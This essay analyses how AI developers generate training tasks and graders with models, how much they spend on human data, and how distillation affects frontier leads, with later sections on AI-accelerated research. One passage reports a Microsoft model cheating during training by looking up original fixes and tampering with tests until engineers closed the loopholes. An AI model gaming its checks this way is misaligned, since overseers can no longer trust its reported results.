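A loop with outside checks can keep going for longer. Ma and colleagues took their merged model, trained new specialists from it in mathematics and instruction following, and merged again. Each new specialist learned from another round of problems with automatic checks, which the model had not made for itself. The merged model went from keeping 94% of the original specialists' gains to keeping 99%, with mathematics and instruction following contributing about equally to the rise. The mathematics gain came entirely from the 2025 AIME, where the score rose by two points. On the 2026 AIME, it fell by less than half a point. The new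 specialists were slightly better than the first generation, so the loop had not stalled, but a single extra round is little evidence of how far it could go.

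## What a frontier developer still needs people for

Most self-distillation still depends on problems, solutions or checks from outside the model. A frontier developer that wants to stop paying people needs another source of new tasks and of the answer keys, tests and rubrics used to score them. It also needs another source of preferences and values, knowledge that nobody has written down, and evaluations that show whether training worked. Models now write many of the tasks and do some of the scoring, but they have made less progress on the rest.

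### Models that set their own problems

*Absolute Zero* (2025) used a single model to write problems and solve them. The model writes a short Python program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The model then predicts the output, finds an input that would produce it, or reconstructs the program from examples. For example, it might write a program that returns the last two digits of 7 to the power n, then try to work out the result for n = 2026. Nobody has to supply the answer, 49, because running the program gives it.

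The model also earns a reward for writing problems of useful difficulty. If it solves a problem in a share p of its attempts, the reward for having written the problem is

r = 1 − p, or 0 if every attempt fails

A problem solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875, while one that is trivial or never solved earns nothing.

The loop started from one program that returned its input. The average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model across coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The gain was 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 13.2 for a 14-billion-parameter model. But Qwen2.5 had already learned from an enormous amount of human-written code, so only the last stage of training used no human data.

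*R-Zero* (2025) tried the same idea with ordinary mathematics questions, which a computer can't simply run. One copy of a model writes the questions and another copy answers each of them several times. The most common answer becomes the answer key. With p now the share of attempts that agree with it, the question writer's reward is

r = 1 − 2|p − ½|

The reward is highest when half the attempts agree. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests. But as the questions got harder, the share of correct answer keys in its training data fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third.

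A follow-up, *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), reports that unguided loops often stop improving early or get worse. Its method shows the question writer a few human-labelled examples each round and includes some in the solver's training. Trained this way, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 3 points higher in mathematics than with R-Zero and matched a model trained on 20 times as much human data.

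Other projects let the model set the problems but take the answers from outside it. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), a model planted bugs in real software projects and learned to repair them, which raised its score on SWE-bench Verified by 10.4 points. *Dr. Zero* (2026) had a model write its own research questions and answer them with a search engine, and reported results comparable to those of agents trained on human-written questions. Both still depend on people, who wrote the software and the pages that the search engine returns, but nobody had to write that material specially for the training.

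### Synthetic tools and environments

Tasks for agents are harder to generate because each needs tools, data and a user as well as a question. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on an earlier Moonshot model, describes how the company produced them:

1. Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and had a model invent over 20,000 more, in fields such as financial trading and robot control.
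2. It created thousands of agents by combining different tools with different instructions.
3. A model wrote tasks for each agent, with a rubric that defined success.
4. Another model played the user, while a simulator produced the tools' responses, including occasional failures.
5. A judge model compared each attempt with the rubric, and Moonshot kept only the successful ones for fine-tuning.

Moonshot used simulated tools to produce tens of thousands of demonstrations for K2 without an expert writing or grading each one. A simulated tool may not behave like the real one, so for software tasks Moonshot ran real code against real tests. K2 scored 66.1 on Tau2-Bench, which tests how well agents use tools on a customer's behalf, but that score reflects all of its training, so we can't tell from it how much the synthetic tasks contributed.

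Microsoft AI automated even more of the construction. For tool use, models wrote the tools, filled a database and devised tasks from only a plain-English description of a setting. Microsoft still mixed the resulting environments with ones that people had curated. For software repair, its agent built working copies for 2.08 million of the 4.87 million code changes it tried. Only 745,452 of those had tests that failed before the change and passed after it, and about a third of these passed the final checks.

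An agent can therefore do the engineering that a vendor would otherwise charge for, but the tests that decided the reward came from the programmers who made the original changes. Microsoft partly replaced those tests too. When a project ran but its task was poor, models added a new bug and wrote tests for it.

People also had to watch for cheating. Microsoft's model looked up the original fix on the internet, searched the project's history for it, and tampered with the tests. Another model flagged suspicious attempts, people reviewed them, and engineers closed the loopholes.

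Of all the kinds of human data, developers seem most willing to drop demonstrations. Moonshot taught a later model to work with images by fine-tuning it on text alone and then using reinforcement learning on visual tasks with checkable results. According to Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), adding human-designed demonstrations of visual work made the model generalise worse. Moonshot suspects that it lacked good enough visual examples, so the result is little evidence of how better demonstrations would perform.

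### Model-written rubrics and graders

For essays and other open-ended requests, K2 acted as its own judge, comparing its answers in pairs and ranking them against rubrics. Moonshot kept training the judge on attempts at tasks with automatic checks, hoping this would also improve its judgment of open-ended answers. People still contributed at several points. The judge's first training included preference datasets, a set of core rubrics described the values Moonshot wanted in its assistant, and the company's data team wrote further rubrics for particular kinds of request.

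A long rubric's usefulness is limited by the grader's accuracy. Suppose a rubric has 40 items and a model misjudges each item 5% of the time, at random. If one attempt meets one more item than another, it will get the higher score only about 58% of the time. Microsoft reduces this random error by grading each attempt several times and averaging the scores.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that all go in the same direction. Microsoft AI found that model-applied rubrics pushed answers towards greater length and more elaborate style. It corrected this with automatic limits on length and with its scoring model trained only on human preferences. The human judgments were useful because they didn't share the rubric graders' bias. For instruction following, Microsoft used expert-written prompts to get the model started on complicated requirements and synthetic prompts to cover as many situations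 as possible.

People also have to choose the values a developer trains into its model, because measurement can't settle what the developer ought to want. Microsoft gives an unsafe answer the lowest possible reward, however well written it is. A model can apply that rule millions of times, but people at Microsoft had to decide that safety outranks quality and how to treat borderline medical questions. Making these decisions takes far fewer hours than labelling answers one by one. Moonshot likewise had people write a set of dangerous requests involving violence, fraud and discrimination, then used models to turn them into more elaborate attacks.

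### Fields with a reliable checker

A developer needs people least in mathematics. In November 2026, OpenAI proved that computing a Fourier transform, which splits a signal of n samples into its frequencies, takes about n times the square root of log n operations in the standard linear-circuit model. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (Maier, 2026) reports that the result has a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. With such a checker, a developer can have a model attempt thousands of proofs and keep the valid ones, even when no mathematician could have written them.

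Somebody still has to choose the question and state it formally. Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement as written, but a mathematician may have to confirm that the statement means what people intended. That is little work compared with finding or checking a long proof.

Formal checking also removes the obstacle that kept proofs out of R1-Zero's training. Microsoft had to work around the same obstacle, because a third of the problems in its science and mathematics set were originally proofs. It had models turn them into questions with a final answer and dropped those that couldn't be converted.

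A test suite can reject code that doesn't work, but it misses some of what programmers care about. For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain gathered views from 18 people at AI developers and environment companies. They quote a researcher who points out that many solutions may pass the tests, but some make better design choices. A poor design may not cause problems until months later, when someone has to change the code.

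### Slow and disputed checks

In the experimental sciences, checking an answer can take longer than producing it. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* contrasts science with mathematics, where the work is text that a computer can often verify. A scientific paper reports the results and leaves out most of the failed experiments, design decisions and arguments with colleagues. Testing a new claim may require a laboratory. If each experiment takes six weeks, a training loop that depends on the results can complete fewer than nine rounds a year, whereas R1-Zero's training involved 10,400 updates.

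Professional work is also hard to grade because experts disagree. Two lawyers may rank the same pair of contracts differently, and it may take a dispute years later to show which contract was better. If one of them writes the rubric, the scores reflect that lawyer's opinion. The developer can average out personal taste by hiring more lawyers, but that means paying for human data again.

Some of the knowledge involved was never written down, so no model can extract it from existing text. Models can, however, make written knowledge easier to learn by rewriting it. Moonshot's Kimi Team trained an early version of K2 on encyclopedia text and measured its accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Accuracy was 23.8% after training on the original text ten times, 27.4% after training on one rewritten version ten times, and 28.9% after training on ten different rewritten versions once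 each. More than two thirds of the gain came from the first rewriting, and when the team extended the method to other collections, it rewrote each one at most twice. Rewriting helped the model remember facts that were already in the source but could not supply missing ones.

Developers can get some unwritten knowledge without commissioning data. Barber and Denain describe coding companies, such as Cursor, that can turn users' activity into training tasks. They also list partnerships between AI developers and software companies, including Anthropic with Benchling in biology and OpenAI with Shopify and Stripe in shopping. They don't know the exact terms, but they expect that the software companies often help build environments or tasks. If such arrangements spread, developers could buy less human data while their models kept learning from people.

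Evaluation needs people for a related reason. A model that grades its own work can't show that its grading is right, so a developer needs some questions whose answers it can trust without relying on the model. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that only 208 of 923 American occupations have a task with at least five prompts in the benchmarks it indexes. Coverage is 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Mercor sells evaluations, and its map includes only public agent benchmarks that models have not yet mastered, so developers' private tests may fill many of the gaps. Still, the gap between the two fields matches the difference in how easily a computer can check their work.

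### What developers spend on human data

If frontier developers could make everything they need from their own models, they would presumably stop buying from people. They are buying more.

| Period | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Scale AI's revenue | Over $1.4 billion |
| 2024 | Surge AI's revenue | About $1.2 billion |
| 2025 | All AI developers' spending on training data, rough estimate | Over $10 billion |
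| Year from September 2025 | Anthropic's spending on environments, as discussed internally | Over $1 billion |
| First half of 2026 | Mercor's revenue | $614 million |
| June 2026 | Mercor's revenue, annualised | $2 billion |

The figure for Scale comes from SemiAnalysis, and the estimate for 2025 comes from The Verge's December 2025 article *Feeding the machine*. The article attributes the estimate to investors and industry insiders, and it attributes most of the money to about five companies. Mercor's figures come from a financial document that The Information obtained, as relayed by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About 91% of Mercor's revenue came from companies that build foundation models. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that revenue at Handshake, a competitor, has grown from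 $550 million to nearly $1 billion a year.

The $10 billion estimate looks high. If five companies shared it equally, each would have spent $2 billion. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total costs for 2025 at $9.7 billion, including $6.8 billion for computation. The remaining $2.9 billion had to cover salaries and everything else as well as data, so Anthropic probably spent well under $2 billion on data. OpenAI could have spent more. Its research and development spending that year was about $19 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), and Barber and Denain imply that roughly half of that was for computation. The known vendors don't account for $10 billion either. Mercor took in less in all of 2025 than in the first half of 2026. The total could still be right if developers' own data teams and many smaller vendors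 make up the difference.

No developer publishes how it divides its data budget among demonstrations, tasks and grading, so the best evidence of a shift is what vendors sell. Mercor, Surge and Handshake used to sell mainly human-labelled data and now also sell environments. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor bought Deeptune, which designs environments, in July 2026. Barber and Denain's interviewees also saw the subject matter changing. One thought that demand for mathematics might be shrinking, while several expected growth in longer tasks and in office work, such as updating customer records or filing expense reports.

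Frontier developers still use human demonstrations. One interviewee saw growing use of supervised fine-tuning for reasoning mixed with tool use. Supervised fine-tuning suits tasks where a good example is fairly easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to build.

### What the spending shows about need

The interviewees estimated that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 each, so $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million of them. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computation for each task during reinforcement learning. On these figures, buying the task accounts for 8% to 45% of the combined cost, and a developer that trains on a bad task wastes more money on computation than on the task itself.

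Total spending on human data is much lower than spending on computation. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's bill for computation and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the bill for the four quarters to September would be about $26 billion, including the cost of serving customers. If Anthropic did spend $1 billion on environments over roughly the same period, that was about 4% of that bill.

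The purchases are good evidence that companies with the strongest models and every available self-distillation method still expect human data to be worth its price. They are weaker evidence that progress would stop without it. Human data costs 4% as much as computing, so a developer might buy it just to save a few weeks, or because it can't tell in advance which tasks will help. Part of the money pays for routine engineering, such as copying existing websites, which SemiAnalysis says developers outsource because doing it themselves is slow. Coding agents could take over much of that work, although one researcher told Barber and Denain that the copies people currently build with AI are often too buggy to use.

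One view is that developers need human input only to get started in each new field, and need less of it over time. People supply some tasks and a way to score them, and models then generate more tasks and learn from their own attempts. The falling interest in mathematics, K2's synthetic tasks and DeepSeek's report that V4 needed only minimal human annotation all fit this view. Rising spending on data also fits if developers are entering many fields at once. If spending on data doubled every year while spending on computation quadrupled, the ratio of data spending to computation spending would halve each year even as data vendors reported record sales.

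The opposing view is that developers will still need people, but for harder work. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), Mercor's chief executive argues that demand for specialised knowledge compounds as models become more capable. He was announcing a $750 million investment in a company that sells this knowledge, so he has a financial incentive to hold this view. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* similarly concludes from the data itself that the remaining gaps are in areas where data is sparse, private or impossible to verify.

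The best support for this view is how developers choose tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees want tasks that the model solves at least 2% or 3% of the time. If it never succeeds, the task may be impossible, and the usual check is to have another expert solve it without seeing the answer. As the model improves, the tasks it still fails become longer, and writing and checking them requires rarer experts. According to one founder, finding these experts is easier than managing them and controlling quality, which includes making sure they don't secretly use a language model to do the work.

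Mercor's own forecast fits either view. Mercor expects foundation-model companies to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, because it plans to sell more to start-ups and large businesses. If its total revenue grows more than threefold, AI developers could still be paying Mercor more than they do now. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor also hopes to win Chinese model developers as clients, so it evidently expects followers to buy human data even when they have stronger models to copy.

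The two views differ on what happens when a developer trains a model for a new profession. If human input is a seed, training in earlier fields should reduce the expert hours that each new one requires. The published evidence is mixed. Microsoft found that practice on science and mathematics problems improved its model's software engineering and tool use, but practice on those tasks did not improve its science and mathematics. Kimi Team reports that reinforcement learning on images raised K2.5's scores on two text-only tests of knowledge and reasoning by about two points. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks don't transfer to other abilities as well as other kinds of tasks. Gains of this size would somewhat reduce the expert hours needed for a new profession, but a developer would still need people who know the work to set the tasks and judge the results.

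## How long a frontier lead lasts when followers can distil

When a frontier developer pays for tasks in a new profession, its model gains abilities that competing models lack. A follower can start copying those abilities as soon as it can query the model. The value of the lead depends on how long the follower takes to copy them and how far the frontier advances in the meantime.

### Lag and gap

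A lead can be measured in time or in capability. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes two time lags. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's present level. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the frontier's present level. The capability gap is the difference between the frontier's and the follower's scores on the same day.

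Published scores are enough to calculate the backward-looking lag. If a follower releases a model on date D, and T is the first date on which any closed model scored at least as high, then

lag = D − T

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied this formula to GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. By then Claude Fable 5 scored 60, so GLM-5.2 was also nine points behind the best closed model.

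The forward-looking lag requires a forecast of the follower's progress. If the gap is G points and each side improves at a steady pace,

backward-looking lag = G / frontier's pace

forward-looking lag = G / follower's pace

Suppose a follower is 8 points behind the frontier and gains 14 points a year, while the frontier gains 28. The frontier was at the follower's level 3.4 months ago, but the follower needs 6.9 months to reach the frontier's present level. A backward-looking lag can therefore be short because the frontier is moving quickly, even if the follower is not about to catch up.

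### Current measurements

Epoch AI compared the best open-weight and closed models on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using its Epoch Capabilities Index. The open-weight models were behind by an average of four months and 8 points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11 points). Eight points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier found an average gap of three months and about 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025, so the closed models' lead has grown slightly on this measure.

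Open-weight models are only a stand-in for followers that distil, since some of their developers may use little or no text from closed models. Epoch AI found a longer lag between countries, with Chinese models trailing American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven months on average.

The lag also varies by field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model in that field. A September test of whether models could follow the assembly of IKEA furniture in photographs found a lag of about seven months.

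Followers look further behind on tests they can't prepare for. *How far behind are open models* estimates a lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks, whose questions developers are not supposed to have seen, and finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The estimate is rough because several of the private benchmarks were not fully private and some of the older scores came from the developers. Epoch AI also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for public ones.

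Many people lowered their estimates of America's AI lead in July 2026 because of Kimi K3. Until then, American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of six to 12 months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Lambert wrote on Interconnects that the lag, which had been debated as six to nine months, had shrunk to perhaps three to five. Mowshowitz put it at four months or more in *On Kimi K3*, with a median guess of six.

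Index scores broadly support Lambert's range. SCSP reports scores of 163 for Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3 on the Epoch index. At 14 points a year, that 5-point gap is a little over four months. scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3, which falls between the scores of two OpenAI models released 4.4 and 5.3 months before it. On the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58% of its weight to agents and short coding tasks, the same method gave a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months.

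The forward-looking estimates of the lead are longer. Anthropic had launched a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April through its Glasswing project. scaling01 estimated the model's score at about 161 by converting Anthropic's own version of the index. If their trends continue, Moonshot would reach that score 8.6 months after the launch, and Chinese models as a whole would reach it after 11 months.

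### Why four months and 8 points don't match

Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, it gains only 4.7 points in four months and takes almost seven months to gain 8.

The mismatch comes mainly from the rule Epoch AI uses to decide that an open-weight model has caught up. Epoch AI resamples its benchmark scores many times and recalculates the index for each sample. An open-weight model counts as level with an older closed model if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. A model that is probably a little worse can therefore count as level, which shortens the lag. The 8-point gap has no such allowance because it is the average difference between the best estimates.

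Kimi K2.6 shows how much the rule can matter. Moonshot released it in April 2026 with a score of 151.6. That beat GPT-5, which scored 150.0 and came out more than eight months earlier, but not Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out five months earlier. The uncertainty ranges for K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlap heavily, so the 5% rule could count them as level.

When Epoch AI requires the open-weight model to have the higher best estimate, the average lag rises to six months. At its usual pace, the frontier gains 7 points in six months, a figure at the edge of the confidence interval for the gap.

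### A simple model of the gap

Suppose a follower can train a student that exactly equals its teacher. It still faces two delays. The release delay runs from the day the frontier developer finishes a model to the day followers can query it. The training delay is the time a follower needs to collect the model's outputs and train on them. When the follower finishes, the frontier has been moving for the whole of both delays. If the frontier gains v points a year and the delays are measured in years,

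gap = v × (release delay + training delay)

Four months is a reasonable training delay for a large model. Epoch AI uses three months as an example length for a new training run, which leaves a month to collect and clean the data.

| Frontier's pace | Release delay | Training delay | Lag | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | None | 4 months | 4 months | 4.7 points |
| 28 points a year | None | 4 months | 4 months | 9.3 points |
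| 14 points a year | 5 months | 4 months | 9 months | 10.5 points |
| 28 points a year | 5 months | 4 months | 9 months | 21 points |

Doubling the pace doubles the gap without changing the lag. Mowshowitz says the same of Kimi K3, which he thinks is fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, "but the months are denser now". Withholding a model increases both the lag and the gap. In the last row, the follower is 21 points behind, or a year and a half of progress at the old pace.

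Outsiders would see less than half of that 21-point gap, because they can compare the follower only with the frontier developer's released model, which is 9.3 points ahead. The models that the developer uses internally are another 11.7 points ahead of the released one.

### What the simple model leaves out

The table gives the gap on the day the follower finishes a model. At the slower pace, if the follower releases a model every four months, the gap grows by another 4.7 points before the next release. The average gap over the cycle is then 7 points, or six months, which is close to Epoch AI's stricter measurement. This agreement doesn't show that distillation causes the observed lag, because a follower that took just as long to work out the frontier's methods for itself would produce the same figures.

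Transfer is also imperfect. Suppose each round of distillation closes only a share f of the distance to the teacher, and rounds are c years apart. The distance that remains after each round settles at

remaining distance = v × c × (1 − f) / f

If the teacher improves by 14 points a year and distillation rounds happen every four months, a follower that closes 80% of the distance in each round ends it 1.2 points below the teacher. One that closes half ends 4.7 points below. The shortfall levels off because a follower that is further behind gains more from the next round. This assumes that the share of the distance closed in each round stays constant. If the teacher moves too far ahead for the follower to learn from its traces, that share falls and the distance grows.

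The follower's own research narrows the gap. If Moonshot's new designs and reinforcement learning add 3 points beyond what its teachers provide, its gap is 3 points smaller. Epoch AI argues that a developer with little computation can overtake the frontier only by inventing better methods faster than its richer competitors, since copying their methods or outputs mainly helps it catch up. It doubts that such developers will do this, because testing new ideas takes a lot of computation and the richest companies can also pay researchers the most. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices.

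The simple model also leaves out computation. A follower with fewer chips must train for longer or train a smaller student, and distillation saves only enough computation to offset part of that disadvantage.

### Unreleased models and delayed releases

Labs can finish training a model months before they release it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after training it. The paper also estimates that Fable 5 came out 114 days after Mythos finished training, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, 105 days before Fable 5's release. At 14 points a year, a 114-day delay adds about 4.4 points to the gap.

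Cloutier and colleagues point out that such delays are not new, so a recent increase in safety testing can't fully explain why open-weight models now seem to catch up faster. GPT-4's delay was almost twice as long as the delay they assume for Mythos. But if progress has sped up, a delay of the same length now covers more of it.

A developer can also sell a weaker model than the one it uses itself. scaling01 thinks that Fable 5 is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview, with more safety training. If so, a follower that trained on Fable 5's outputs would not have learned directly from Mythos Preview, but it would still have had a very good teacher, since scaling01 estimates that Fable 5 scored only about a point lower.

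A developer loses revenue while it withholds a model. Withholding it delays followers only if competitors also wait, because followers can learn from whichever frontier model comes out first. If Anthropic holds back a model for five months and OpenAI releases an equally strong one after a month, followers wait only one month to start distilling most abilities. Anthropic would keep a longer lead only in fields where its model was better than OpenAI's.

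Epoch AI says the true gap may be larger than its four-month average because the average leaves out unreleased models. A frontier developer gains most from keeping a model to itself when the model can speed up the developer's own research.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that this is happening comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on model performance, training computation, staffing and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

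METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the change. It tentatively estimates that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when the analysis included other developers' models. If the usual 14 points a year rose by the same ratios, a four-month lag would mean a gap of 5.1 to 13.5 points, or 6.5 points at the 1.4 ratio. These conversions are rough because METR relied on Anthropic's own version of the index. Much of METR's evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent messier work.

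The acceleration is hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Anthropic's unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible. He says counting the newest internal models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. A follower watching only public releases could therefore believe it was keeping up while the gap widened.

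In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review in November, almost four months after mid-July.

The public version omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning as a result. The redactions also suggest that Anthropic believes its competitors lack useful information about its methods, even though they have been able to query its models for years.

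### What a model's outputs do not pass on

A follower that collects Claude's solutions to programming problems gets examples of good programming. The solutions don't reveal how Anthropic chose the training tasks, designed the rewards or ruled out methods that failed, because two developers could use quite different training methods and produce models that give nearly the same answers.

Research methods can spread without distillation, through gossip between researchers, people changing jobs, and teams that reconstruct an innovation from public information, according to Epoch AI. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI announced o1, several other developers produced reasoning models within months. Just knowing that something is possible can persuade competitors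 to work on it. Secrecy therefore delays the spread of methods more than it prevents it. Frontier developers can also copy what followers publish.

A follower can't copy computing capacity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows why it matters so much to the pace of research. She reasons that a model's ability depends on both the computation used to train it and the efficiency of the training methods, so if better methods alone double the rate of progress, the methods must be improving at more than twice the old rate. She uses a range of two to three times the old rate to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration.

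Finding better methods requires researchers' work and computation for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, which gives

rate of discovery ∝ √(research work × experimental computation)

If computing power grows no faster than before, making discoveries two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much research work. She raises this to perhaps ten times, because the easiest discoveries run out sooner when research moves faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models. Both figures are uncertain, and the second is based on staff's impressions of their own productivity.

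Suppose a follower distils a student that is as good at AI research as the leader's model. By the same formula, if the student does as much research work as the leader's model but has a tenth of the computation for experiments, the follower makes discoveries about 32% as fast as the leader. If the follower can also run only a tenth as many copies of the student as the leader runs of its own model, the figure falls to 10%. These figures count only the follower's own discoveries, so copying methods would raise its overall rate of progress.

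Some of the acceleration reaches the follower, because a student that learns to write experiments and debug training code will speed up the follower's research once both delays have passed. By then, the leader will have moved on to a better research model. The size of the follower's speedup depends on its chips as well as on the quality of the student.

### The case that followers stay close

Whitfill argues in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that AI-driven research might not secure the leader's position. In his example, OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A follower then uses GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and takes the lead without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

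This requires enough access to GPT-8 to do serious research with it. Replies in Whitfill's thread suggest that the leader could keep its best models internal and sell much weaker or narrower ones. It could also limit how much each customer uses, which would work well if AI research takes a lot of computation. A few million exchanges may be enough to train a student on existing skills, but a follower would need daily access to have GPT-8 run its whole research program.

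The historical record gives more support to the idea that followers catch up. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three periods and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first strong closed model of each. Open-weight models did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, when it was more than a year old. An updated version of DeepSeek-R1 then matched o1-preview after 8.5 months, and Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time has halved with each period.

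Three periods are too few to establish a trend, and Cloutier and colleagues chose the models and benchmarks for each one themselves. A follower that matches the first model of a period can also still be behind the frontier. In the latest period, OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 51 days on average, so roughly three more would have come out while K2.6 was catching up with Opus 4.5. The faster catch-up is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that the distance to the newest closed model has hardly changed.

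A short lead can reduce the reward for developing a frontier model. Kimi K3 came out 49 days after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Axios reports that it placed higher than Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking of text models and cost 40% less. Lambert argues that strong open-weight models cut the profits frontier developers can reinvest and make investors less willing to fund those developers. He also thinks catching up costs less than inventing because followers already know which approaches work.

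If Lambert is right, distillation slows the frontier as well as shortening the follower's delay. In the simple model, cutting the frontier's pace from 28 to 21 points a year reduces the gap from 9.3 points to 7, even if the lag stays at four months. Lambert doesn't expect this slowdown to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the most valuable companies in the world.

Leading has been very lucrative so far. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since it released Claude Code, its coding agent, in May 2025. Their firm still preferred Fable 5 for daily work even though K3 scored higher on the tests they had chosen. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's software around the model and partly to the difference between benchmarks and real work. A follower that distils a model's answers doesn't get the leader's software or customers.

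### The case that the gap widens

A *soft takeoff* is a rapid but continuous rise in AI capabilities. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* examines whether one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, during a soft takeoff. It treats progress as a stock of ideas. Each project can keep an idea secret or share it with everyone, and a project with access to more ideas progresses faster.

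The essay measures a lead both in ideas and in clock time, and the lead in ideas can grow while the lead in clock time stays constant or shrinks. Suppose one project has 100 secret ideas, another has 10, and each project's stock doubles every year. The leader is ahead by 90 ideas now and by 180 a year later. But the follower always needs about 3.3 years to reach the leader's current stock, because 10 must double about 3.3 times to become 100. If both stocks instead double every six months, the lead in clock time falls to about 1.7 years, while the lead in ideas grows faster.

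With distillation, followers can use a released model to reproduce many of the leader's abilities without learning the ideas behind them. Even if the leader keeps those ideas secret, followers can obtain the abilities once the model is released and they have had time to train their own. Distillation can hold the lag to a few months, but the gap in ability can still grow. If the frontier's pace doubled every six months, the gap at a constant four-month lag would quadruple in a year.

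Cotra considers what happens if the acceleration compounds because better models speed up the research that produces still better ones. A naive extrapolation would then lead to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. A follower four to nine months behind might lack comparable AI for a crucial part of that year. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, though that is weaker than evidence that acceleration will continue.

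The leader also has more computing power to exploit its advantage. In April 2026, Epoch AI warned that frontier developers could widen their lead by running more of the best AI on their own research, even if the difference in computing power stayed the same. It thought the gains then might be noticeable but were not yet decisive. METR's later estimate that the pace at Anthropic had doubled makes the warning considerably more serious.

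Trends by developer point the same way, though they rely on only a few models each. scaling01 estimates that Anthropic has been gaining 25 points a year on the Epoch index with Mythos Preview included and 18 without it. Moonshot has been gaining about 14. If those trends held, Anthropic's lead over Moonshot would grow by 4 to 11 points a year, even though Moonshot could have distilled Anthropic's released models throughout the period those trends cover.

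Limits on followers' access to chips would strengthen the leader's position. Epoch AI expects export controls to help keep the gap between American and Chinese models from narrowing much over the next two or three years. Stolen weights could erase the lead immediately by giving a follower the model itself, even if the developer had never released it. The follower would still need chips to run it at scale.

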